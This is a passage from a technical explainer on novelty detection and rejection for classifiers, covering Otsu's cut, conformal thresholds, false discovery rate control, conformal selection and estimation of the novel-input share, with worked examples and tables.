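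Otsu's method always splits the scores into two groups, even when there is only one. Suppose scores follow the bell curves from the earlier example, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and 3 for novel ones, and 1% of a batch is novel. Separating the novel inputs perfectly would give a between-group variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 3², or about 0.09. Cutting the familiar inputs in half gives about 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.6², or 0.64. Because the method chooses the cut with the largest between-group variance, it cuts through the middle of the familiar group.

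For comparison, the last column of the next table uses the cut that makes the fewest mistakes in telling familiar inputs from novel ones.

| Novel share of the batch | Familiar inputs flagged by Otsu's method | Familiar inputs flagged by the cut with fewest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 23% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 48% | 0.1% |

As novel inputs become rarer, the best cut moves towards the novel group, because false alarms start to outnumber missed novel inputs, but Otsu's cut moves towards the familiar group. In a batch of 200 with two novel inputs, Otsu's cut would flag both of them along with about 94 familiar inputs. An operator who estimated π from the size of the flagged group would conclude that nearly half the stream was novel.

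*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Otsu's method inside a detector called DART to split each batch of images into a provisional familiar group and a provisional novel group. DART then updates its average features for each group and scores an image by its distance from the two averages. The paper does not test Otsu's cut as the threshold for accepting or rejecting images.

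DART works well when batches are balanced. In the main tests, each batch contained 100 familiar and 100 novel images, with noise, blur or other damage applied to both groups. With ImageNet as the familiar data and 95% of familiar images accepted, DART accepted 19.2% of novel images, averaged over types of damage and collections of novel images. The next best method accepted 59.3%. Test batches can therefore help separate the two groups after conditions change.

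The advantage depends on having enough novel images. In a test with undamaged images, DART accepted 14.3% of novel images when half of each batch was novel, 23.0% when a fifth was, and 68.6% when a tenth was. Lee and colleagues largely fixed this problem by starting with five balanced batches and then updating more slowly. DART then accepted 14.0% of novel images when a tenth of each batch was novel and 30.2% when a hundredth was. But those balanced batches require a supply of novel inputs before the ordinary stream begins, and an operator who doesn't know how many novel inputs to expect usually doesn't have one.

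DART can also confuse familiar and novel images when conditions affect them differently. When Lee and colleagues damaged the familiar images severely and the novel ones only lightly, its AUROC fell to about 0.3%, meaning it had almost perfectly swapped the two groups. They consider such a difference unlikely when all images come from the same environment. That seems reasonable for a camera in bad weather, but less so for a stream that combines several sources.

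Balachandran found a similar weakness in detectors that store the inputs they classify as novel and compare later inputs with them. A batch with no novel inputs still contains some unusual familiar ones, which the detector stores as novel. Similar familiar inputs are then more likely to be classified as novel, so the detector stores more of them. When novel inputs made up 1% of the stream and arrived in bursts, the detector did worse than a frozen copy of itself in all 96 settings. With bursts and novel shares of up to 10%, the average loss in AUROC was 0.163, and more than 90% of the stored "novel" inputs were familiar. Freezing the detector prevents this, but its threshold can still flag nearly twice as many familiar inputs as intended.

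## Conformal thresholds and what they guarantee

In Balachandran's tests, thresholds set on held-out familiar inputs hit their target. Conformal calibration sets such thresholds with a proven limit on how often the detector flags familiar inputs. The limit holds for any novelty score, good or bad, and for a calibration set of any size, and it doesn't depend on π, the share of novel inputs. But conformal calibration doesn't limit how often novel inputs get an answer, which usually worries an operator more.

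### From a novelty score to a p-value

The operator sets aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training the classifier or the novelty detector. These form the calibration set. Each one gets a novelty score, where higher means more unusual, and so does the new input. The conformal p-value of the new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

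With 19 calibration inputs, a new input that scores above all of them has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. If three calibration inputs score at least as high, the p-value is 4/20, or 0.20. The operator chooses a rate *a* and flags the input when its p-value is at most *a*.

The proof uses only ranks. Suppose the new input is familiar and no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 familiar scores. Its p-value is its rank from the top divided by n + 1, so the rule flags it only when that rank is at most a(n + 1). The chance of this is the number of ranks up to a(n + 1), divided by n + 1, which is at most a. Ties only raise the p-value, so they make false flags rarer.

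With 19 calibration inputs and a chosen rate of 0.05, only an input with the top rank is flagged, which happens to one familiar input in 20. With a chosen rate of 0.12, inputs with the top two ranks are flagged, and the false alarm rate is 10%. The limit applies to each familiar input, so it holds whatever share of the stream is novel.

In the four-group example, suppose the novelty score is the likelihood ratio, which ranks the groups D, C, B, A. With a large calibration set, the p-values are about 0.03 for D, 0.15 for C, 0.30 for B and 1 for A. A rate of 0.05 therefore flags only D, which holds 3% of familiar inputs. Breaking ties at random would also flag a sixth of C, bringing the share of familiar inputs flagged to 5%.

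The argument requires the n + 1 familiar scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Drift in the familiar inputs breaks exchangeability, and so does calibrating on examples the detector was trained on.

### An average over calibration sets

The 5% limit applies to the average false alarm rate over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The operator has only one set, and the rate with that set may exceed 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result to quantify this variation. With continuous scores, the false alarm rate for a particular calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where k is a(n + 1) rounded down.

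For a target of 5%, the standard deviation of the real false alarm rate across calibration sets is 4.8 percentage points with 19 calibration inputs, 2.2 points with 99 and 0.7 points with 999. With 19, the chance that the real rate is above 10% is 0.9 to the power 19, or 13.5%. About one operator in seven would therefore get more than twice the intended rate of false alarms for as long as they kept the same threshold. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits the average rate across calibration sets.

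Bates and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee. They enlarge the p-values so that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the false alarm rate stays within its limit at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. As a result, the detector catches fewer novel inputs for a given limit on false alarms. That tradeoff seems reasonable for someone who will use one calibration set for a year.

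### One threshold for novelty and another for likely errors

A combined rejector also has to limit errors on familiar inputs. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can calibrate several thresholds together. The operator lists candidate pairs of thresholds in advance and tests each pair on labelled calibration data. The null hypothesis is that the pair breaks at least one of the limits, and the operator may use any pair for which the test rejects this hypothesis. Each p-value in this method is for a pair of thresholds, not for an individual input as in conformal prediction.

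Suppose an operator wants to reject at most 20% of familiar inputs and to be wrong on at most 5% of the familiar inputs it accepts. The rule that rejects B and D meets both limits, with rates of 18% and 2.4%. In a typical sample of 1,000 labelled familiar inputs, it would reject 180 and make 20 errors on the other 820. If the true rejection rate were 20%, 180 or fewer rejections would occur about 6% of the time. If the true error rate were 5%, 20 or fewer errors would occur less than 0.1% of the time. The p-value for the rule is the larger of these two probabilities, 0.06.

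That is small enough if the operator tests only this rule and tolerates a 10% chance of a wrong verdict. With 20 candidate rules, the Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the 10% by 20, so each rule needs a p-value of at most 0.005. This rule then fails the test even though it meets both limits. A sample of 10,000 would be more than large enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe less conservative corrections, such as testing the rules in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure.

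The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 calibration images. One threshold decided which images to reject as novel, and the other decided how many candidate classes to list for an accepted image. The limits were 5% for rejected familiar images and 1% for accepted images whose true class was missing from the list. With the allowed chance of failure set to 10%, the best procedure broke a limit in 10% of random splits of the data, so it was barely stricter than it needed to be. The detector also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet images as novel, but this was a test result on one collection of novel images and carried no guarantee.

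*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for limiting the average loss, rather than guaranteeing a limit with high probability. For each threshold, the method adds up the losses on the n calibration inputs, adds the largest loss the new input could have, and divides by n + 1. It then picks the least strict threshold for which the result is within the limit. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to the conformal threshold above.

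The proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any input. This holds for the fraction of familiar inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. It fails for selective risk, because rejecting more inputs also shrinks the group over which the operator averages the errors. In the four-group example, loosening the novelty threshold adds groups A, B, C and D in turn, and the selective risk is 2.0%, 8.7%, 8.2% and 8.6% after each step. Tightening the threshold to reject C therefore raises the risk from 8.2% to 8.7%. For losses that can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, the average loss under conformal risk control can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

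The method can handle several limits by taking the strictest of the thresholds they require. This doesn't work for the pair of limits that a combined rejector needs, because meeting a limit on familiar rejections requires accepting more inputs and meeting a limit on errors requires accepting fewer. Learn then Test doesn't have this restriction.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) recovers a guarantee for selective risk from the stability of the threshold. If adding or removing one calibration input hardly changes the average loss, the risk can exceed its limit by only a small amount, β. The operator estimates β by resampling the calibration data and tightens the target accordingly. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% on accepted images, β was about 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without the correction and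 slightly above it with the correction. Learn then Test rejected considerably more images, as expected from its stricter guarantee. The resampling estimate of β has no finite-sample proof, so the corrected method's guarantee is a little less certain than the theorem's.

Two more papers treat the acceptance rate as a separate target. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) calibrates one threshold for acceptance and another for the list of classes, aiming for the shortest lists that meet a required acceptance rate and a limit on risk among accepted inputs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a certificate that covers the risk, acceptance probability and usefulness of the deployed system together, even after a search over pairs of thresholds. It notes that the classic guarantees for selective classifiers cover a single target chosen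 in advance.

Familiar data can support joint limits on the familiar acceptance rate, selective risk, and other averages over familiar inputs, such as the rate of especially harmful errors. Checking the error limits requires class labels, but checking the acceptance rate does not. Some combinations of limits may still be impossible to meet with a given classifier or amount of data.

The amount of calibration data limits which thresholds can be certified. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) certified thresholds for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy, correcting for 315 candidate rules at 95% confidence. With that correction, a rule must accept at least 171 calibration images to be certified at a 5% error limit, even if it makes no errors on them. With 1,000 calibration images, the best threshold accepted 84.8% of test images and was wrong on 2.05% of those, less than half the limit. With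 250, no threshold could be certified for a score based on distance in the network's features. The study used one training run and only familiar images, and Gogulapati states that the guarantee does not extend to changed data.

### Novel inputs that pass

Suppose a detector has a valid conformal guarantee of accepting 95% of familiar inputs, but also accepts every novel input. If 500 of 10,000 inputs are novel, it accepts 9,025 familiar inputs and all 500 novel ones, so the novel share rises from 5% of all inputs to 5.25% of accepted inputs. Reviewers handle the 475 rejected inputs, all of them familiar, and the answers users receive become slightly less reliable.

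An uninformative score would leave the share at 5%. A detector makes things worse only if it ranks novel inputs as more familiar than the familiar ones, as MCM did on colorectal tissue. The conformal guarantee holds equally for such a detector, an uninformative one and an excellent one. In the four-group example, familiar acceptance is 95% in both the near and far versions, but many more novel inputs are accepted in the near version, and nothing in the calibration set distinguishes the two.

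Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control to data that have changed since calibration, but their extension doesn't cover novel inputs. It weights each calibration input by how probable it is in deployment relative to calibration. This works only if every kind of labelled input that can arrive in deployment also had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. A novel input has a label that never appears in that set, so reweighting can't account for it.

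They also give an unweighted bound on the harm from an arbitrary change. That bound adds one term for each calibration input, so with 1,000 calibration inputs and a novel share of 1%, it allows an increase of 10 in the average loss, even though the loss can't exceed 1. Simple arithmetic gives a better limit. If the classifier gives wrong answers to at most 5% of familiar inputs, at a novel share π it gives wrong answers to at most (1 − π) × 5% + π of all inputs. At a novel share of 5%, that is 9.75%. The operator has to know π to use this limit, and nearly all of the increase comes from assuming that no novel input is rejected.

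### Flagging a whole batch

A fixed false alarm rate can also make reviewers spend most of their time on familiar inputs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, a 5% rate flags 495 familiar inputs, so even if the detector catches all 100 novel ones, 83% of the flagged inputs are familiar. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of flagged inputs that are familiar, counting the fraction as zero when the detector flags nothing.

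The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, limits the false discovery rate across a batch of m inputs to a chosen level f. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most f · k/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. A cut-off of t flags at most t · m familiar inputs on average, so if it flags k inputs in all, the fraction of those that are familiar is roughly t · m/k or less. The procedure picks the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below f.

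The standard version of this result assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually low scores, every new input looks more novel. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence causes too many false alarms in Fisher's method, an older test of whether a batch contains any novel inputs. With a large calibration set and three times as many new inputs, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. They also prove that this is a form of positive dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates, so the procedure's false discovery rate is at most f times the fraction of the batch that is familiar. Biscio, Mazoyer and Vejling (2025), in *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control*, cite a later theorem that the rate equals this bound whenever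 f(n + 1)/m is a whole number, as with 999 calibration inputs, 100 new ones and a limit of 0.1.

The cut-off adapts to the share of novel inputs without requiring an estimate of that share. The next table uses the bell curves from the test of Otsu's method, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and 3 for novel ones. It assumes a limit of 10% and a very large calibration set.

| Novel share of the batch | Familiar inputs flagged | Novel inputs flagged | Familiar, of the flagged | Novel, of the accepted |
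|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 36% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 72% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 82% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 91% | 5.0% | 8.7% |

Unlike Otsu's cut, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off gets stricter as novel inputs become rarer. But it is stricter than necessary when novel inputs are common. When half the inputs are novel, only 5% of the flagged inputs are familiar, although the limit is 10%.

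Storey's estimate recovers some of this slack. The p-values of familiar inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of novel inputs should gather near 0, so most p-values above some middling cut-off h belong to familiar inputs. Scaling up their number gives an estimate of the familiar fraction:

estimated familiar fraction = (1 + number of p-values at or above h) / (m · (1 − h)).

The operator then runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with f divided by this estimate in place of f. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below f, although the same correction can fail for other positively dependent p-values. In the last row of the table, a perfect estimate of the familiar fraction would raise the share of novel inputs flagged from 91% to 96%.

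### Nineteen calibration inputs and ten new ones

Small calibration sets can prevent these procedures from flagging anything. With 19 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and the next is 0.10. For a batch of ten and a limit of 0.1, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.01 × k. It therefore flags nothing unless at least five of the ten inputs have a p-value of 0.05, which requires scoring higher than every calibration input, or all ten have p-values of 0.10 or less.

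Suppose the ten p-values are 0.05 four times, then 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. The procedure flags nothing, although four of the ten inputs look stranger than anything in the calibration set. Two p-values exceed 0.4, so Storey's estimate with h = 0.4 puts the familiar fraction at (1 + 2)/(10 × 0.6), or one half. This raises the limit to 0.2, and the kth smallest p-value is now compared with 0.02 × k. Three inputs at 0.05 would now be enough, so the adjusted procedure flags all four.

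The original procedure would also have flagged the same four inputs, with the same scores, if a fifth input in the batch had a p-value of 0.05. So whether one customer's description goes to a reviewer can depend on what other customers sent that day. That may be acceptable for an overnight batch, but it's awkward for a system that has to answer each input as it arrives.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, study these limits in general. The procedure can flag a total of k inputs only if

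1/(n + 1) ≤ f · k/m.

With 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 new ones and a limit of 0.1, the procedure can flag inputs only if it flags at least 10. If the batch contains 10 novel inputs and the detector separates them perfectly, the procedure finds them all. If the batch contains five, the procedure finds 3.1% of them on average, and no detector can do better.

If the novel inputs have to meet this condition by themselves, k is π · m and the batch size cancels out. The calibration set then needs at least 1/(f · π) − 1 inputs. For a limit of 0.1, it needs 49 when the novel share is 20%, 999 when it is 1%, and 9,999 when it is 0.1%. The procedure is valid for every π, but an operator who doesn't know π can't tell whether the calibration set is large enough to find anything.

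With 1,000 calibration inputs, the stronger guarantee for a particular calibration set raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.0046. The smallest number of inputs that the procedure can flag in a batch of 1,000 then rises from 10 to 46, so even a perfect detector can't be relied on to trigger a flag unless at least about 4.6% of the inputs are novel.

A large enough calibration set doesn't ensure that the procedure finds many novel inputs either. Hennhöfer and Preisach found in simulations that detectors with the same AUROC could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of novel inputs they found. AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, whereas the procedure uses only the very low ones when novel inputs are rare. On eight real datasets, the procedure sometimes found few anomalies even though the calibration set was large enough in principle. An operator can still check the condition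 on n, m and f before deployment without labels, which at least rules out designs that can't work.

### Better estimates and firmer bounds

Storey's estimate depends on the cut-off h, and no single cut-off is best. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (Gao and Roquain, 2026) takes the smallest estimate over many cut-offs and multiplies it by a correction factor that keeps the false discovery rate within its limit. The factor approaches 1 as the batch grows. Gao and Roquain prove that the procedure has close to the best power available from methods of this kind, without assuming anything about the distribution of the scores of novel inputs.

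Their second estimator, the interval version, is for novel inputs that look more ordinary than most familiar ones. These inputs have large p-values, so Storey's formula counts them as familiar. The interval version uses a range of p-values that contains few inputs and ignores the p-values above it. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 new ones, half of them novel, the plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flagged 99.7 inputs on average, the min-Storey version 107.6 and the interval version 112.6.

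The interval version estimated the familiar fraction at 0.71 when it was 0.50. Overestimating this fraction errs toward fewer false discoveries, but an operator who used it to infer the novel share would expect 29% instead of 50%. Even the best of the three procedures left most of the 500 novel inputs unflagged, because the detector gave many of them unremarkable scores, and a better estimate of the familiar fraction wouldn't change those scores.

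The false discovery rate is also an average over batches, so a rate of 10% could mean nine batches with no false flags and one in which every flag is false. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, instead bound the fraction of familiar inputs among those flagged in the current batch. Under exchangeability, the joint distribution of the familiar p-values depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch. They simulate this distribution many times to construct a curve that has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of lying above the fraction of familiar p-values below the cut-off, at every cut-off simultaneously. The bound is the maximum number of flagged familiar inputs implied by the curve, divided by the total number flagged.

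Because the bound holds at all cut-offs simultaneously, an operator can choose a cut-off after seeing the results. Under the ordinary procedure, someone who sets f to 0.05, finds too few flags and then tries 0.10 no longer has a valid guarantee. In tests that included a search for drug compounds, the simulated bounds were considerably tighter than earlier ones.

### Whether the false discovery rate suits deferral

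A limit on false discoveries makes sense when each flag starts something expensive, such as a fraud investigation or a laboratory test. When a classifier passes doubtful inputs to a person, a needless review usually does less harm than a wrong answer. The harm comes from novel inputs that the classifier accepts. The false discovery rate doesn't count these, so it is zero even for a detector that never flags anything.

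In the four-group example, minimizing expected loss and limiting false discoveries lead to very different decisions about group D. With the usual weights, which count a review as a quarter as bad as a wrong answer, declining D reduces expected loss as soon as the novel share exceeds 0.25%. With a 10% limit on false discoveries, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts to flag D only when the novel share reaches about 47%, or 31% if the operator knows the familiar fraction exactly. Between 0.25% and 31%, the procedure stays within its limit but lets through every novel input in D, which holds 60% of all novel inputs.

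A limit on false discoveries also implies a judgment about how harmful a needless review is compared with a wrong answer to a novel input. When the share of novel inputs is 31%, a tenth of the inputs in D are familiar. If declining D becomes worthwhile at that point, each needless review must do as much harm as nine wrong answers to novel inputs. An operator could choose a far looser limit, such as 90%, but the right value would then depend on the harm from each kind of error and on the group, and the procedure would lose the simple interpretation that makes it attractive.

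The table of bell curves supports the same conclusion. In every row, less than 10% of flagged inputs are familiar, but the novel share of accepted inputs rises from 0.6% to 8.7%. Limiting the share of familiar inputs among those flagged therefore doesn't limit the share of novel inputs among those accepted, and users receive answers only to accepted inputs.

### Selecting answers to trust

Conformal selection applies the same tools to the inputs that the classifier answers. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) develops it for tasks such as shortlisting drug candidates, where the user wants few failures on the list. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) adapts it to the outputs of large models, such as draft reports on X-ray images. The method selects the reports that a hospital can use as they are and leaves the rest to experts.

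The method needs calibration examples for which someone has checked the output. A second model predicts how reliable each output is. For a new output, the p-value is

(1 + number of calibration outputs that are bad and have at least as high a predicted reliability) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few bad outputs looked as trustworthy as this one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects outputs with small p-values, and on average at most a fraction f of the selected outputs are bad. For a classifier, the fraction of selected outputs that are bad is the total error rate among accepted inputs. Users care much more about this rate than about the fraction of flagged inputs that are familiar.

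The guarantee requires the new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) states the same condition for conformal selection in general. The condition fails if the calibration set contains only familiar inputs and the deployment stream contains novel ones. This failure is harmful because the calibration set has no examples of confident answers to novel inputs, so the p-values don't account for them.

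Suppose the operator of the four-group classifier wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong and ranks inputs by confidence, which puts the groups in the order A, C, D, B. In large samples of familiar inputs, accepting A, C and D gives an error rate of 3.1%, and adding B would raise it to 8.6%, so the procedure accepts only A, C and D. If 20% of deployment inputs are novel, the procedure still accepts the same groups, but 24% of the accepted answers are wrong. The novel inputs also loosen the test slightly, because they increase the number of accepted inputs but not the number of errors predicted from the calibration set.

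Calibrating on a labelled sample of the deployment stream would restore the guarantee. If 20% of the sample were novel, the procedure would accept only group A, where 3.7% of answers are wrong. The operator wouldn't need to know π in advance, since the sample would contain novel inputs in the right proportion. But experts would have to check the sample, the mix would have to stay the same afterwards, and no such sample exists on the first day of deployment.

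## Estimating the share of novel inputs from unlabelled data

After a few weeks in operation, a classifier has processed thousands of unlabelled inputs. An operator can try to estimate π, the share of novel inputs, by comparing these with a sample of familiar inputs, such as held-out training data. Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation, because the deployment data mix familiar and novel inputs, and the operator has a separate sample of only the familiar ones. Most papers estimate the familiar share, 1 − π, but any error in that estimate produces an equally large error in π.

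### What the two samples determine

Suppose that 10% of inputs in the four-group example are novel, and that both samples are large enough for the operator to know every frequency exactly. The table covers the far version, where most novel inputs fall in group D, and the near version, where 40% of them fall in group A. Each ratio is a group's deployment frequency divided by its familiar frequency.

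| Group | Familiar | Deployment, far | Ratio, far | Deployment, near | Ratio, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.635 | 0.907 | 0.670 | 0.957 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.933 | 0.145 | 0.967 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.138 | 1.15 | 0.148 | 1.23 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.087 | 2.90 | 0.037 | 1.23 |

Even with exact frequencies, the operator can't work out that 10% of inputs are novel. The far stream would have the same group frequencies if 30% of inputs were novel and fell into the four groups with frequencies 0.483, 0.117, 0.180 and 0.220. This alternative comes from relabelling familiar inputs that make up 20% of the stream as novel. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, show that the same relabelling works for any mixture. Every share from 10% to 100% therefore fits the data equally well.

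The novel share does have a lower limit. In the far version, familiar inputs can make up at most 90.7% of the stream, because 70% of them fall in group A and a larger familiar share would require more inputs in A than the stream contains. Sanderson and Scott note that the largest possible familiar share is always the smallest ratio, across groups, of deployment frequency to familiar frequency. The smallest possible novel share is therefore 9.3% in the far version and 4.3% in the near one.

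The two samples thus give a lower bound on π but no useful upper bound. The size of the gap follows from the mixture formula. At any x, the ratio of deployment to familiar density is (1 − π) + π · g(x), where g is the likelihood ratio. If g_min is the smallest value of g, the lower bound is

π · (1 − g_min).

The bound is 93% of the true share in the far version, where g_min is 0.07, but only 43% in the near version, where g_min is 0.57. These percentages don't depend on π, so if the novel share in the near version rose to 30%, the bound would be 12.9%.

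### Irreducibility

When g_min is zero, the lower bound equals the true share. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-supervised Novelty Detection*, called this condition irreducibility, meaning that the novel distribution is not a mixture of the familiar distribution and something else. The near version violates it, since its novel distribution is 57% familiar distribution and 43% something else.

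Irreducibility still allows a lot of overlap, because it requires only some kind of familiar input that novel inputs never, or almost never, resemble. In the earlier example of bell-curve scores, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and 3 for novel ones, g falls towards zero as the score falls, so the condition holds. If the novel scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, g never drops below 0.11, and the estimate would be only 89% of the true share even with unlimited data. Novel inputs whose scores vary more than those of familiar inputs can therefore break the condition even when the two averages are far apart.

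An operator can't check irreducibility from the two samples. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that a check would need a sample of the novel distribution. In the near version, the stream could contain 10% novel inputs, with 40% of them in group A, or 4.3% novel inputs, with none in A. Both possibilities produce identical data, but only the second satisfies irreducibility.

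### From ratios to an estimate

The obvious estimator divides the input space into many regions, computes the ratio in each, and takes the smallest. It works badly on real samples because the smallest ratio is often small by chance. Suppose each sample contains 1,000 inputs, 10% of the stream is novel, and there are 100 regions with about ten familiar inputs each. Several regions will probably have a ratio below 0.5 by chance, which would suggest that more than half the stream is novel.

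Blanchard, Lee and Scott's own estimator allows for sampling error in every region, and it converges to the largest possible familiar share for any pair of distributions. But it is computationally infeasible, according to Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*. Their alternative, best bin estimation, uses a classifier to reduce each input to one number:

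1. Train a classifier to tell familiar inputs from unlabelled ones, so that a high score means "probably familiar".
2. Score held-out inputs from both samples.
3. For each cut-off, divide the fraction of unlabelled inputs above it by the fraction of familiar inputs above it.
4. Add an allowance for sampling error to each ratio, and choose the cut-off with the smallest total. The ratio at that cut-off, without the allowance, is the estimated familiar share.

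(Storey's estimate, used with conformal p-values, is nearly the same ratio with a cut-off fixed in advance.) Apart from a factor very close to 1, the allowance is

[√(ln(4/δ) / 2n_u) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2n_f)] / (fraction of familiar inputs above the cut-off),

where n_u and n_f are the sizes of the unlabelled and familiar samples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Dividing by the familiar fraction penalizes cut-offs that leave few inputs to count.

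If each sample in the far version has 2,500 inputs, δ is 10%, and the sample frequencies happen to be exactly right, group A alone has a ratio of 0.907 and an allowance of 0.078, for a total of 0.985. Groups A and B together have a slightly higher ratio, 0.912, but a smaller allowance, 0.064, so their total is 0.976. The method therefore uses both groups and estimates the novel share at 8.8%. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, the allowances are close to zero, so the method uses A alone and estimates 9.3%.

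Garg and colleagues prove that the random part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves it. The estimate also has a systematic error of at most π times the ratio of the fraction of novel inputs above the best cut-off to the fraction of familiar inputs above it. If some cut-off has familiar inputs above it and no novel ones, the systematic error disappears and the estimate converges to the true share. The classifier's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

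Even with a 1/√n rate, estimating a small novel share takes a lot of data. In the example with 2,500 inputs per sample, the standard error for groups A and B is about 1.2 percentage points. It would be about the same if the novel share were 1%, so the operator couldn't tell 1% from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 90,000 inputs per sample.

Irreducibility alone doesn't guarantee any rate of convergence. It permits cases where g gets close to zero only among extremely rare familiar inputs, and Yao and colleagues explain that the estimates can then converge arbitrarily slowly. A stronger assumption, that some "anchor set" contains familiar inputs and no novel ones, gives a rate of about √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample. This rate omits a constant that depends on the anchor set. If only one in 100,000 familiar inputs falls in the set, a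 sample of 10,000 will probably include none of them.

### Using inputs known to be familiar

Narasimhan and colleagues train a network to separate familiar from unlabelled inputs and convert its output into an estimate of the density ratio. They then average this estimate over a set of "strictly inlier" inputs, which novel inputs never resemble, instead of searching for the smallest ratio. The true ratio on strictly inlier inputs is exactly 1 − π.

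The set could consist of prototypical training examples or a random part of the familiar data. In the experiments, it was a random 5% of the familiar test images. A random set is risky because the true ratio, averaged over all familiar inputs, equals the fraction of the stream that falls where familiar inputs can occur. In the four-group example, that is the whole stream (0.635 + 0.140 + 0.138 + 0.087 = 1), so the estimated novel share would be zero. A set taken only from group A would give an estimate of 9.3%.

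The shortcut probably did little harm on collections such as house numbers, which hardly overlap with the familiar data, the CIFAR-100 photographs. An operator who expects novel inputs to resemble familiar ones should choose prototypical examples.

### Errors in experiments

Garg and colleagues tested best bin estimation on image and text collections, treating some classes as familiar and the rest as novel. They also tested a version that retrains the classifier in rounds. Each round estimates the familiar share, removes that fraction of the unlabelled training inputs, starting with those that look most familiar, and trains the classifier again. This counters the tendency of large networks to gradually memorize the unlabelled sample and then give its familiar inputs low scores.

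In the next table, half of the unlabelled inputs are novel and the errors are in percentage points. The sample sizes include both training and held-out sets.

| Task | Sample sizes | Best bin | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against the other five | 2,500 to 12,500 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, cats against dogs | 500 to 2,500 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 2,500 to 15,000 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
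| Handwritten digits, 1 against 7 | 500 to 3,000 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Film reviews, positive against negative | 5,000 to 6,250 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The results in the "best bin" column are somewhat optimistic, because Garg and colleagues stopped training where accuracy on labelled test data was highest, and an operator would have no such data. They did not use labelled test data this way for the retrained version. Whether retraining helps also depends on the network. On the five-against-five CIFAR task, retraining raised the error of a simpler network without convolutions from 17.7 to 22.5 points.

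An error of 3 percentage points is small when the share of novel inputs is 50%, but it exceeds a share of 2%. Garg and colleagues also varied the share, but they left out low shares of novel inputs for CIFAR and the film reviews because every method gave trivial estimates there. Many operators face such low shares, so the table provides little evidence about their case.

### When the mix of known classes changes

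All these methods assume that familiar inputs have the same distribution in deployment as in the familiar sample. If that is false, the lower bound is invalid. Suppose group C rises from 12% to 24% of familiar inputs, group A falls from 70% to 58%, and no novel inputs arrive. The smallest ratio is then 0.58/0.70 = 0.83, and the operator would conclude that at least 17% of the stream is novel.

Label shift is a common kind of change that is easier to handle. The proportions of the known classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, there may be more burns and fewer sprains this year, but employers describe both injuries as they did before. Open-set label shift adds a novel class.

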